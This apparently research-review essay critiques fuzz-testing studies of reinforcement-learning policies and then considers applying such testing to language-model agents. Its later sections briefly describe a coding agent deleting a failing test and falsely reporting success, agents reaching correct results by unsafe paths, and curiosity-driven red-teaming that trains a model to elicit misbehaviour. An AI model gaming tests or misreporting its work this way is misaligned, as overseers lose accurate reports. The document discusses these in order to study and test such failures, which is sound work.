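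In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every run, the same as the number of initial seeds. The simplest explanation is that this version drops a seed as soon as a mutation of it fails, so each seed yields one failure and the run ends when none are left. In MountainCar, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran almost the same number of tests and found almost the same number of failures (1,045 and 1,048), even though they measure novelty very differently. A shared rule for dropping seeds could explain that too. The CARLA results fit this explanation less well, since CureFuzz found 140 failures from 100 initial seeds, but it may have added new seeds to the pool during the run.

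This greatly affects the comparison. A tester whose fuzzer ran out of seeds after four hours would draw new ones and continue. The 12-hour totals show how these implementations perform when run unattended, but they are weak evidence about whether curiosity or sequence similarity is useful guidance.

Kang and colleagues measure how early each method finds failures by plotting the cumulative number of failures against time in hours and calculating the area under the curve. A method that finds failures at a constant rate for 12 hours has an area of six times its total. Most of the methods that ran for the full time are close to this, so the area adds little to the failure counts. An exception is QDFuzz in BipedalWalker, which found fewer failures than random testing (7,330 compared with 8,026) but had a larger area (54,275 compared with 48,439) because it found many early and then slowed down.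 A tester with only a few hours might therefore have done better with QDFuzz.

The areas under the curve for the fuzzers that stopped early are not comparable with the rest. CureFuzz had found all 1,045 of its MountainCar failures by the fourth hour. If the curve stayed at that level until the twelfth hour, those last eight hours would add 8,360 to the area. The reported area is only 943, so the calculation must have ended when the fuzzer did, which penalizes CureFuzz for finishing early.

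The average number of mutations needed per failure is also hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues report about one for MDPFuzz in MountainCar, but its hit rate of 1.31% means it ran about 76 tests per failure. They may have counted the mutations between a failing start and its original seed. If so, most failures were one mutation away from one of the 10,000 initial seeds, and the gradual search for lower rewards over many generations contributed little.

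### What counts as a unique failure

Kang and colleagues treat two failures as distinct if either their starts or their state sequences differ. They argue that a car can hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly. That is true, but the definition also separates failures with the same cause. When starts are continuous, two tests almost never have identical starts, so nearly every failing test counts as unique.

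The results suggest that the filter rejected hardly any of random testing's failures as duplicates. Random testing's rates of unique failures in the three environments were 0.91%, 1.81% and 6.61%. These agree within sampling error with the policies' ordinary failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%, estimated from 1,000 starts each. In MountainCar, where only the car's starting position varies, the 5,731 "unique" failures may all lie in a few short stretches of the valley.

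Bartlett and colleagues are much stricter, since they count a cluster of similar failing episodes as one unique failure. By that standard, MDPFuzz's 11,945 failures in BipedalWalker amount to 13, and its 291 failures in CARLA to two. This also changes the ranking. QDFuzz comes first in BipedalWalker with 16.4 unique failures, ahead of random testing with 15.8, and MDPFuzz drops from first to last in CARLA.

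The clusters seem to reflect real differences between failures. When Kang and colleagues examined four failures in BipedalWalker, the two from one cluster were forward falls after the robot lost its support while moving slowly, and the two from another were backward falls. Four examples are too few to show that clusters correspond to causes in general, but a developer would probably want to treat those two kinds of fall separately.

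### Diversity and overlap

Each cell in the table gives the average number of clusters, first for input diversity and then for output diversity.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
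| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

In the abstract, Kang and colleagues write that methods such as SeqDivFuzz excel at uncovering diverse crash *behaviors*. The BipedalWalker results do not support this. SeqDivFuzz scored 8.0 for input diversity but 2.0 for output diversity, level with the lowest in the table, which means that the robot's falls were not varied even though the starts were. In one passage they mistakenly give the 8.0 as output diversity, though they describe it correctly later. The 8.0 is also uncertain, because it comes from an average of only 97 failures per run and has a standard deviation of 75%. The claim has more support in CARLA, where SeqDivFuzz had the second-highest output diversity, but that result also varied widely.

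A score of 2.0 probably means the method found no clear clusters. The silhouette score used to choose the number of clusters is defined only for two or more clusters, so two is the minimum if each method's failures are clustered separately. Twenty of the 36 values in the table are exactly 2.0, with no variation between runs.

Random testing's scores cast doubt on input diversity as a measure. Random testing draws every start independently, so its failures are a fair sample of all failures, yet its input diversity is only 2.0 in all three environments. Failures in a few isolated groups form more natural clusters than failures spread evenly, so a method that misses large areas can score higher than one that covers everything.

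Biagiola and Tonella avoided part of this problem when they used these measures in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023). They pooled the failures from all methods, clustered them once, and counted how many clusters each method reached. With shared clusters, a method that covers more of the same space gets a higher score. Kang and colleagues do not say whether they did this. The BipedalWalker scores suggest they did not, because it is hard to see how 97 failures could fall into eight shared clusters while random testing's 8,026 fell into only two.

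Kang and colleagues also compared the failing starts that different methods found and saw almost no overlap. They conclude that the methods explore different regions and recommend combining them, for example by running MDPFuzz for quantity and QDFuzz for variety. The lack of overlap is weak evidence for this advice, though the advice may be good. Two runs of random testing would also share almost no failing starts, because they would almost never draw exactly the same 15 numbers for BipedalWalker's terrain. A better test would be to check how often one method's failures lie close to another's, or to cluster all the failures together and count the clusters that only one method reaches.

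### How CureFuzz lost its lead

In the original CureFuzz experiments, CureFuzz found far more failures than MDPFuzz. The 2026 comparison reversed this:

| Environment | Study | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | CureFuzz paper | 126 | 658 |
| BipedalWalker | 2026 comparison | 11,945 | 1,000 |
| CARLA | CureFuzz paper, reinforcement-learning policy | 120 | 295 |
| CARLA | 2026 comparison | 291 | 140 |

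In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz's total rose by half, while MDPFuzz's rose 95-fold. The studies certainly differ in two ways. First, He, Yang and colleagues ran the original MDPFuzz code with its slow density calculation, whereas Kang and colleagues ran a version that was many times faster. Second, CureFuzz stopped early in the 2026 comparison but kept finding failures throughout the 12 hours of the original one.

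MDPFuzz's slow density calculation could account for CureFuzz's entire original lead in BipedalWalker. He, Yang and colleagues do not report how long an episode took. If it took 0.097 seconds, as in the 2026 comparison, each test would have taken 1.067 seconds with MDPFuzz and 0.108 seconds with CureFuzz, including analysis time. CureFuzz would then have run about ten times as many tests, more than enough to find five times as many failures.

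Stopping early widened the gap between CureFuzz and random testing but probably did not cause it. CureFuzz's hit rate in BipedalWalker was 1.14%, compared with 3.32% for MDPFuzz. At that rate and 0.108 seconds per test, it would have found about 4,600 failures in 12 hours, still fewer than random testing found. The way CureFuzz discards seeds may have lowered its hit rate, though. If it discards a seed after the first failure, it can't return to an area where failures are common, and MDPFuzz probably finds many of its failures by returning to such areas.

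CureFuzz's settings may also have affected its results. Lin and colleagues found that the settings in its code differ from the formulas in the paper. In their experiments, they set the factor for curiosity, $\beta$, to 0.01. Under the published formula, the curiosity term for a highly novel seed with a score of 0.36 would then be only $e^{0.0036} \approx 1.004$, compared with 1 for a seed with no novelty. If Kang and colleagues used a similar value, curiosity barely affected which seeds CureFuzz picked, although it could still have affected which ones it kept.

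The reversal in CARLA needs a different explanation, because density calculation takes less than a second and a test takes 18 seconds. Kang and colleagues tested a different driving policy, varied more of the scene and used a stricter oracle, so CureFuzz may have been less suited to the new task. The reversal may also be due to chance. The standard deviations were about 160 failures for MDPFuzz and 58 for CureFuzz, so five runs are too few to establish that MDPFuzz was really better.

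## What the failures found are worth

MDPFuzz found 11,945 failures in BipedalWalker, too many for a developer to examine one by one. A failure reveals a fault in the policy only if another policy could have avoided it. Developers also need to be able to use the faults, for example by retraining the policy on them or building a monitor that warns of the next failure.

### Could any policy have avoided the failure?

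Many of the collisions MDPFuzz found in ACAS Xu came from starts in which, according to Pang and colleagues, the two aircraft will collide unless one turns. Such a collision reveals a fault in the policy only if the aircraft started far enough apart for a turn to prevent it. At the speed limit of 1,100 feet per second, an aircraft making the strongest turn the networks can advise, 3 degrees per second, takes about four seconds to move 500 feet sideways. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at that speed close about 9,000 feet in the same time. A collision therefore reveals a fault if they start 20,000 feet apart and the policy never turns, but if they start 5,000 feet apart, no advice can keep them from passing within 500 feet of each other.

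*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) shows that a failure was avoidable by comparing the tested policy with itself in an easier situation, rather than with an optimal policy, which testers do not have. A state $t$ *relaxes* a state $s$ if, whenever some policy succeeds from $s$, some policy also succeeds from $t$ under the same random events. Removing a car from a highway relaxes the state, because a driver who gets through the heavier traffic could make the same moves with one car fewer. If the tested policy gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the crash was avoidable.

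The argument also works with probabilities. Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that the tested policy fails from $s$, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If the policy fails more often from the easier state, then

$$P_\pi(t) > P_\pi(s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t)$$

Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time from $s$ and 30% of the time from $t$. Some policy must be able to keep failures from $t$ to 10% or less, so at least 20 of the 30 percentage points are avoidable.

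Estimating these probabilities takes many runs, so the quicker version of the test fixes the simulator's randomness and compares single runs. When the policy fails, the oracle tries up to 500 slightly harder versions of the state and reports a fault if the policy succeeds in one of them. When the policy succeeds, an extended version of the oracle looks for failures in easier states. The changes have to be small because a policy that crashes in moderate traffic will rarely succeed in much heavier traffic.

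Eniser and colleagues' fuzzer tests states in the middle of an episode as well as at the start. It takes a state from its pool, or occasionally a fresh initial state, and walks randomly from it for up to three steps in a highway game and up to 25 in Lunar Lander and BipedalWalker. Some walks use actions sampled from the policy, because purely random actions can quickly put a lander in a state it cannot recover from. The fuzzer adds the resulting state to the pool only if it is more than a set distance from every state already in it. The table shows how many faults the fuzzer found in 24 hours with and without this novelty filter, averaged over eight runs.

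| Game | Easier version of a state | Faults with the novelty filter | Faults without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | One car fewer ahead | 71.2 | 96.2 |
| Lunar Lander | Lower ground, which leaves more time to land | 59.1 | 336.2 |
| BipedalWalker | Smoother terrain | 13.3 | 12.8 |

In Lunar Lander, the fuzzer found less than a fifth as many faults with the filter, because filling the pool took longer. The faults it found were further apart, with an average distance of 1.8 instead of 1.1. In much of the other work on fuzzing policies, novelty guidance also increased the variety of failures without increasing their number.

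Highway is simple enough to calculate which failures were avoidable. On average, the relaxation test identified 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures, or 89%. In Lunar Lander, a search for better actions showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable. That share may be lower for ordinary starts, since a random walk can leave the craft falling too fast to save. Still, a tester who counted every crash as a fault would have reported at least twice as many faults as there were.

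The test misses a fault when the policy also fails in every harder version of the situation. If a driving policy never brakes for trucks, adding traffic will not turn its crash into a success. The test also relies on a person to judge which situations are easier. Removing a car makes the situation easier in Highway, where the other drivers keep their lane and speed. In a simulator with more realistic traffic, the gap might let another car arrive sooner and create a new danger.

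*Gimitest* (2026) applies the test to Cart Pole by reducing the pole's starting angle, and reports over 100 faults. Even this change does not always make the task easier, because a pole that leans left while swinging right may be easier to catch than an upright pole with the same swing. But when the environment has no randomness, the exact order of difficulty doesn't matter, because a failure was avoidable if *any* policy can succeed from the same state.

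Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second policy succeeds from the same start. On random starts, their second policies failed 0% of the time in MountainCar and BipedalWalker and 2.5% of the time in CARLA. This check doesn't require judging which situations are easier, but it does require a better policy than the one under test, and developers who had one might prefer to deploy it.

The check wrongly discards an avoidable failure whenever both policies fail and a third would have succeeded. Starts where one good policy fails are likely to be hard for another, so this could happen more often than the 2.5% suggests. The tested CARLA policy failed from 7.2% of random starts. If the second policy failed only on starts where the tested policy also failed, the check would discard about a third of the failures. The actual share was probably smaller for random testing, where counted failures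 made up 6.6% of tests, but fuzzers that seek out difficult starts may have a larger share discarded. In CARLA, the check can also count an unavoidable failure as avoidable, because random traffic may give the second policy an easier drive.

### Does retraining on failures help?

Pang and colleagues retrained the ACAS Xu networks on 13,600 time steps from failing episodes and the same number from random ones. They labeled each failing step by hand with the best action for avoiding the collision. In another 12 hours of fuzzing, MDPFuzz found 29 failures in the retrained networks, down from 139. Average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts hardly changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

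This is a large improvement, but it depended on people who knew the right answers. A person can work out which way an aircraft should turn, but choosing four motor speeds for every step of a stumbling robot is much harder. The reward comparison also can't rule out new rare failures. Before the repair, fewer than one in 1,000 of MDPFuzz's mutated starts led to a collision, so 3,000 ordinary starts are too few to detect new collisions at a similar rate.

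*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* describes the same kind of repair using CureFuzz's failures, again with hand-picked actions. After the repair, CureFuzz found 55 failures of four distinct types, which the paper reports as a 73% reduction. The baseline is unclear. A 73% drop to 55 implies about 204 failures before the repair, but CureFuzz averaged 268 in the main experiment, which would make the drop 79%.

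Neither experiment tested the repaired networks with a different fuzzer. A fuzzer may keep returning to the same kinds of starts, so a policy could improve on those and get worse on others. Kang and colleagues tested for this in BipedalWalker by retraining the policy on each method's failures and then running all six methods against each retrained policy.

The researchers put 10,000 steps from failing episodes and 90,000 from the policy's original training into a replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the algorithm learns. Each failing step had ten times the weight of an ordinary one, so slightly more than half of the training examples came from failing episodes. The researchers did not label correct actions, so these examples show that certain actions led to a fall, but not which actions would have prevented it.

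The second and third columns of the table below show the failures each method found in 12 hours, before and after the policy was retrained on that method's failures. The last two columns come from a separate set of 1,000 random starts, on which the original policy failed 16 times.

| Source of failures for retraining | Own count before | Own count after | Failures on 1,000 random starts | New failures among these |
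|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | 773 | 664 | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 | 1,414 | 19 | 15 |

Retraining on QDFuzz's failures cut the number of failures QDFuzz found by 41.5%, the largest drop in the table, but the failure rate on random starts rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. A rise of three failures in 1,000 could easily be chance. It is more worrying that the retrained policy failed from 15 starts where the original had succeeded, although it succeeded from 12 of the 16 where the original had failed.

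Some of this turnover may be noise. BipedalWalker applies small random forces to the robot at the start, so unless Kang and colleagues fixed the randomness, even the original policy might fall on different terrains in a second run. Running the original policy twice on the same 1,000 terrains would show how much turnover to expect without retraining.

The next table shows how much the number of failures found by each method changed after retraining. Negative numbers are improvements.

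| Retrained on failures from | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
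| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

Retraining the policy on QDFuzz's failures cut the number QDFuzz found by 41.5%, but MDPFuzz then found 30.7% more failures than before, and random testing found 15.1% more. Retraining on failures from random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz or SeqDivFuzz reduced QDFuzz's count by more than 41.5%. The 41.5% drop therefore seems to reflect how easily QDFuzz's count falls after almost any retraining, and is poor evidence that varied failures make better training data.

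CureFuzz finds about the same number of failures regardless of the training data. In the main comparison, it appeared to stop after one failure per seed. If it did so here too, the number of failures would be a poor measure of a policy's robustness.

SeqDivFuzz's failures are the only ones that reduced every method's count. Kang and colleagues write that the reductions range from 17.5% to 79.5%, but their table gives a range of 2.0% to 79.5%. They credit SeqDivFuzz's removal of redundant tests, which is plausible but hard to reconcile with its low output diversity in BipedalWalker. Its set was also the smallest, with only 85 failures, so it is surprising that it gave the most consistent improvement. They report a single figure for each combination, with no measure of variation, so the result may be due to one lucky round of training.

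The counts also depend on how many tests each method ran, which Kang and colleagues do not report for the retraining experiments. Random testing found 4,399 failures before retraining, compared with 8,026 in the main comparison, so it probably ran at a very different speed. Two measures of the same thing also disagree. After retraining on G-Model's failures, random testing found 27.6% more failures, but the failure rate on the 1,000 random starts fell from 1.6% to 1.3%. The share of tests that failed in each run would show whether this disagreement comes from speed or from chance in the smaller sample.

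### Showing the policy what to do instead

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) gets examples of correct behavior without hand labeling. Its system searches for many different ways to complete a task, such as a level of the video game Super Mario Bros. When the policy fails a test, the system takes steps from successful runs that passed near the same place and trains the policy to imitate them. It raises the share of these examples gradually so that the training data doesn't change abruptly.

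The Mario experiments also include a comparison that the BipedalWalker experiment lacks, in which a copy of the policy trains for longer instead of being repaired, with a similar number of episodes. In Mario's third level, extra training did not make the policy safer, but the first round of repair brought the share of failed tests close to zero. The repaired policy still earned little reward because it died at a place the tests didn't cover. A second round added successful examples from there, and the reward rose.

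The fourth level went less smoothly. The first round fixed most of the original failures but caused so many new ones elsewhere that the policy became less safe overall. If the researchers had retested only the original failures, they would have judged the first round a success. After the second round, only one test still failed, in three of the five runs.

A developer can also use faults during training. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) start some training episodes from states where the current policy performs poorly, so that it can find a better response by trial and error. They identify these "bug states" with a version of the relaxation test, in which a state counts as a bug if the policy repeatedly earns less reward there than in a harder state.

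The method was tested in six environments, with five training runs each. Among policies with similar rewards, it clearly reduced the number of bug states in Lunar Lander and a highway game, and reduced it slightly in two grid games. Results were mixed in BipedalWalker and an intersection game. Training with the method also produced high-reward policies slightly less often.

The method starts at most half of the training episodes from bug states, and fewer when rewards are changing sharply. If too many episodes start this way, the policy can forget how to handle ordinary starts. It can also overfit when there are only a few different bug states, so the researchers lowered the limit to 35% in one grid game. However, their algorithm draws training starts from the same pool of states that it uses to count bugs, so a lower count may mean only that the policy has practiced those states. A separate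 pool would be a better test.

### Can failures train a warning system?

The failures could be used to build a monitor that detects danger without changing the policy. Pang and colleagues found that neuron activations differ between failing and normal episodes, and they built a monitor from those activations. It groups known activations into normal and abnormal clusters and raises an alarm when a new activation is too far from the normal ones. They used 6,000 examples, half from failures, and set aside 20% for testing.

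The detector's AUC was above 0.78 for all five models. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal example a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. An AUC of 0.78 is useful for ranking examples but weak for an alarm. A detector with that AUC could, for example, catch 71% of failures and raise false alarms in 29% of normal cases. If 16 of every 1,000 episodes failed, it would catch about 11 and raise about 285 false alarms.

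Even 0.78 may be too high. Pang and colleagues split the examples at random and do not mention keeping whole episodes together. If one of two nearly identical moments from the same crash lands in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector is tested on something very close to what it trained on.

The monitors that Kang and colleagues trained in BipedalWalker look far more accurate. Each monitor receives the robot's observations and actions over 25 consecutive steps and predicts whether the episode will end in a fall. They trained one monitor on each method's failures and tested each monitor on the failures from all six methods. Accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 100%, and was at least 95% in 29 of the 36 combinations. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 5.2%.

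However, the monitor received the last 25 steps before the fall for each failing episode, and 25 steps from a random point for each successful one. BipedalWalker simulates 50 steps per second, so the monitor has to distinguish the final half-second before a fall from ordinary walking. By then the robot may already be toppling, and a simple check of its tilt might do nearly as well. Falls with different causes probably also look similar in the last half-second, which could explain why the monitors work across methods.

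An early-warning test would use 25 steps that end well before the fall, for instance 50 or 100 steps earlier, and show how accuracy declines as the warning time increases. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to such a test. Its monitor also observes only the policy's behavior and predicts safety violations accurately about halfway through an episode, with few false alarms. That leaves far more time to stop the policy or hand control to a safer one.

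High accuracy can also hide missed failures, because only 30% of the examples in Kang and colleagues' data came from failing episodes. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 70% of the time. The lowest accuracy, 93.2%, came from a monitor trained on random testing's failures and tested on CureFuzz's. Its false-alarm rate was 0.24%, so nearly all of its errors must have been missed failures. If failures also made up 30% of the test data, the monitor missed about 22% of them.

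False alarms also add up, because a monitor in use makes repeated predictions throughout an episode. A 300-step episode contains 12 separate 25-step stretches. If each stretch has a 0.24% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, about 2.8% of safe episodes would trigger an alarm. The original policy falls in only 1.6% of episodes, so most alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every fall.

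## Whether the method carries over to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools and reading their results. A coding agent, for example, might receive a repository, the instruction "Fix the bug in the date parser", and tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. These form its initial state, and the log of messages and tool results is its state sequence. The oracle might be tests hidden from the agent.

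The fuzzing loop would work on this coding agent, but most of its calculations rest on assumptions that better suit a walking robot. The most similar experiments suggest that guidance toward failure carries over well, while guidance toward novelty mainly adds variety.

### Altering text and files

MDPFuzz measures sensitivity by dividing the change in reward by the size of the nudge. Text has no equivalent measure of size, because the number of characters changed doesn't show how much the meaning changed. Changing "do not overwrite the settings" to "do now overwrite the settings" alters one letter and reverses the instruction, while renaming a function throughout the repository can alter thousands of characters and should make no difference to a competent agent. Random character changes would also mostly produce typos and code that doesn't run.

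Fuzzers for language models therefore choose from a list of meaningful changes. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) tests groups of models that plan and write code together. Its fuzzer uses a language model to rephrase, expand or condense a request, or insert something into it, without changing its meaning. It then scores each change by how much the new plan and code differ from the originals. This score is a kind of sensitivity that doesn't require measuring how large the change to the request was.

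Tests can also change the agent's environment, as *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) does for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Its rules require that the objective stay the same, that the edits be few and easy to check, and that the designer predict how a successful run would have to differ. For the coding agent, such a change could be moving a configuration file or installing an older version of a library.

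The altered task must still be possible, which is easier to check in coding than in driving. If a known correct fix still passes the hidden tests in the altered repository, the agent could have succeeded, and the tester doesn't need a second, better agent to show it.

Mutation also relies on similar starts leading to similar behavior. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) warns that small changes to a prompt can lead an agent to choose different tools, give them different inputs and get different results. If every rewording makes the coding agent behave in an unrelated way, mutating a start from which it nearly failed is no better than drawing a new one.

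### Novelty when the whole history matters

MDPFuzz assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so its density formula uses only adjacent states. A coding agent, however, reads its whole log before each action. Suppose that in one run it repairs the parser, runs the visible tests, sees them pass and reports success. In another run it deletes the failing test, reads two unrelated files, runs the remaining tests, sees them pass and reports success. Both runs end with the same steps, but the second report is false because of the earlier deletion. A density over adjacent pairs can register the deletion as unusual but cannot connect it to the report.

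Treating the entire log so far as the state would restore the Markov property. But then almost no state would occur twice, and each would be longer than the one before, so fitting a Gaussian mixture to them would not be useful. There is also little data, since *AdaT$^2$* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, limits its suites to 50 or 150 transformed tests, whereas MDPFuzz ran hundreds of thousands of tests in its fastest environments.

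CureFuzz's prediction error would be easier to transfer, since a network can convert each message into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) for the predictor to train on. However, averaging the error over a log of 200 messages would hide a single disastrous command. Texts on the same subject also tend to have similar embeddings, so "I deleted the backup" and "I kept the backup" may be hard to tell apart.

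A simpler option is to record only the sequence of tools the agent uses, such as "read, edit, test". The fuzzer can then track which sequences it has seen. But this record omits what the agent edited, so a run in which it repairs the parser looks the same as one in which it changes the expected answer in a test.

Code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks, but it is somewhat useful for language-model agents because part of the agent is ordinary software. This part, the *harness*, runs the model's tool calls and controls which ones are allowed. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the points where a harness branches depending on the model's output. In the code that handles tool actions, existing tests covered every outcome at only 38% of these points and no outcome at 39%. A fuzzer that targets the untested branches has a good chance of finding bugs in the harness, though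 it would reveal little about the model's judgment.

### How many repeats a failure needs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the coding agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next from the same start. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Luitz, Takher and colleagues, 2026) makes tests reproducible by replacing the model's replies with prepared ones. This works for testing the harness but removes the model's decisions, which are what a policy fuzzer tests.

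Suppose the agent fails 5% of the time from the original start and 15% of the time from a mutated one. A standard calculation gives the number of runs per start needed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $p_1 = 0.05$, $p_2 = 0.15$ and their average $\bar p = 0.10$,

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 140$$

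The comparison takes about 280 runs in total. If each run lasts five minutes, that is more than 23 hours for a single mutation.

Using fewer runs is unreliable. With 20 runs, a start with a 5% failure rate has a 26% chance of failing at least twice, and a start with a 15% failure rate has an 18% chance of failing at most once. With four runs, the agent has an 81% chance of succeeding every time from the first start and a 52% chance from the second.

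A fuzzer doesn't always need this precision. A single clear failure proves that the agent can fail from that start. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs 59 runs at a 5% failure rate or 19 runs at 15%. The tester needs the larger experiment to show that a mutation made the agent worse or that a repair made it better.

Restarting from the middle of a run can reduce the computation needed for testing. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) branches conversations between an agent and a simulated customer instead of repeating each one from the beginning. On a set of airline tasks, one full conversation per task with a branch budget of two revealed failures in 40 tasks and used 473,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). Five full conversations per task revealed failures in just as many tasks but used 903,000 tokens. A tester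 could branch a coding run by copying the repository halfway through. However, branches share their beginning, so they can't replace the independent runs in the calculation above.

### When the only reward is pass or fail

If the coding agent earns 1 for passing the hidden tests and 0 for failing them, every mutated start that has not failed earns 1, the highest possible reward. It can never score lower than its seed, so MDPFuzz's reward test would add no starts to the pool, and only novelty could.

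Sensitivity also changes meaning. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time from a given start, with or without a nudge. Two runs still have different results 9.5% of the time, and the fuzzer counts that difference as sensitivity. If the agent fails half the time, two runs differ 50% of the time. The fuzzer would therefore favor starts where the agent is unreliable. Those may well be good seeds, but the measurement no longer shows whether the nudge mattered. It also gives a score of zero to more than 90% of the starts with a 5% failure rate, so the fuzzer would never pick them.

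In Cart Pole, where all successes also earn the same reward, the fuzzers did better than random testing in the 2024 replication but worse when Lin and colleagues gave them only successful starts.

A more detailed score would help. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) changes how a simulated customer behaves, guided partly by which sub-goals the agent failed to complete. With at most 20 runs per task, this reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's average chance of completing an airline task four times in a row from 24% to 8%. But even with the ordinary customer, the agent usually failed at least once in four runs, so random testing would also have found plenty of failures.

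A fuzzer that searched for long runs instead of using a detailed reward might just collect hard tasks. Struggling agents often take more steps, and longer runs usually fail more often. However, *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found that this link reverses after accounting for task difficulty.

### Failures that look like successes

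A coding agent's failure can be harder to detect than a robot's fall, because the agent can pass every test with a date-parser fix that works only for the dates in those tests. *Failure as a Process* also points to work on "lucky passes", in which an agent succeeds through brittle trial and error. *AgentAtlas* (2026) adds that an agent may reach a correct final state by an unsafe path. An oracle that checks only the final result would miss, for example, an agent that copied private data into a public file before repairing the parser.

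Testers often have a second language model judge the result, which introduces more errors. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, measured the accuracy of such judges with the F1 score, which is high only if a judge catches most failures and raises few false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect judge. GPT-4o-mini, the judge they chose, scored 0.79 for unsafe answers, 0.71 for navigation requests and 0.96 for requests to control a car's functions.

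These errors matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, the judge flags 40 real failures and about 48 good runs, so more than half of the reported failures are false. Guided search can make this worse because it keeps starts that receive bad scores, including those the judge scores wrongly, and then produces more like them.

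### What longer episodes do to the break-even rule

Guidance has to raise the hit rate by a larger factor than it raises the time per test. This was difficult in BipedalWalker, where an episode took only a tenth of a second. Sorokin and colleagues ran about 900 tests in two hours, or one every eight seconds. At that rate, one second of novelty computation per test would require a 12.5% higher hit rate to break even. For a coding agent with five-minute runs, the same second would require only a 0.3% higher hit rate. The computation time is nearly negligible for runs that long, so the value of novelty guidance depends on whether it finds failures more often.

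A fuzzer that runs each start twice to measure sensitivity needs twice the computation, however long an episode lasts. A language model may also take far longer than a second to read a whole log and judge its novelty.

*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) provides an example of this rule. It compared ordinary simulated users with simulated users guided by strategies for provoking failures, testing six models for four hours per run. The guided method completed 2,895 conversations and the unguided one 5,655, so each guided conversation took about 1.95 times as long. But guidance raised the failure rate from 19.2% to 82.7%, a factor of 4.3. It therefore found about 2.2 times as many unique failing conversations in the same time (2,394 compared with 1,084). The strategies make conversations harder, so some of the extra failures may have been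 unavoidable for any assistant.

### Novelty in the prompt

The first attempts to reward novelty in tests of language models looked at the test prompts. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) trains one model to write prompts that cause another to misbehave. Besides terms that keep the prompts varied and close to a reference model's text, the reward includes

$$R(y) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

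where $R(y)$ scores how bad the response $y$ is, each $B_i(x)$ measures how much the prompt $x$ differs from earlier ones, and $\lambda_i$ sets the weight of that measure. The novelty of a prompt falls as the model repeats it, much as a familiar state loses its bonus in random network distillation. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes two systems from 2024, Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming, that applied quality-diversity search to prompts.

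Later work uses a language model to judge what is new. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model generates tasks for another, and 1,330 of 5,000 generated tasks counted as interestingly new. *SIRAJ* (2025) applies more directly to agents. It uses a model to generate safety tests that differ from earlier ones in the agent's expected path or in the hazards of its environment. However, the agent may not follow the expected path.

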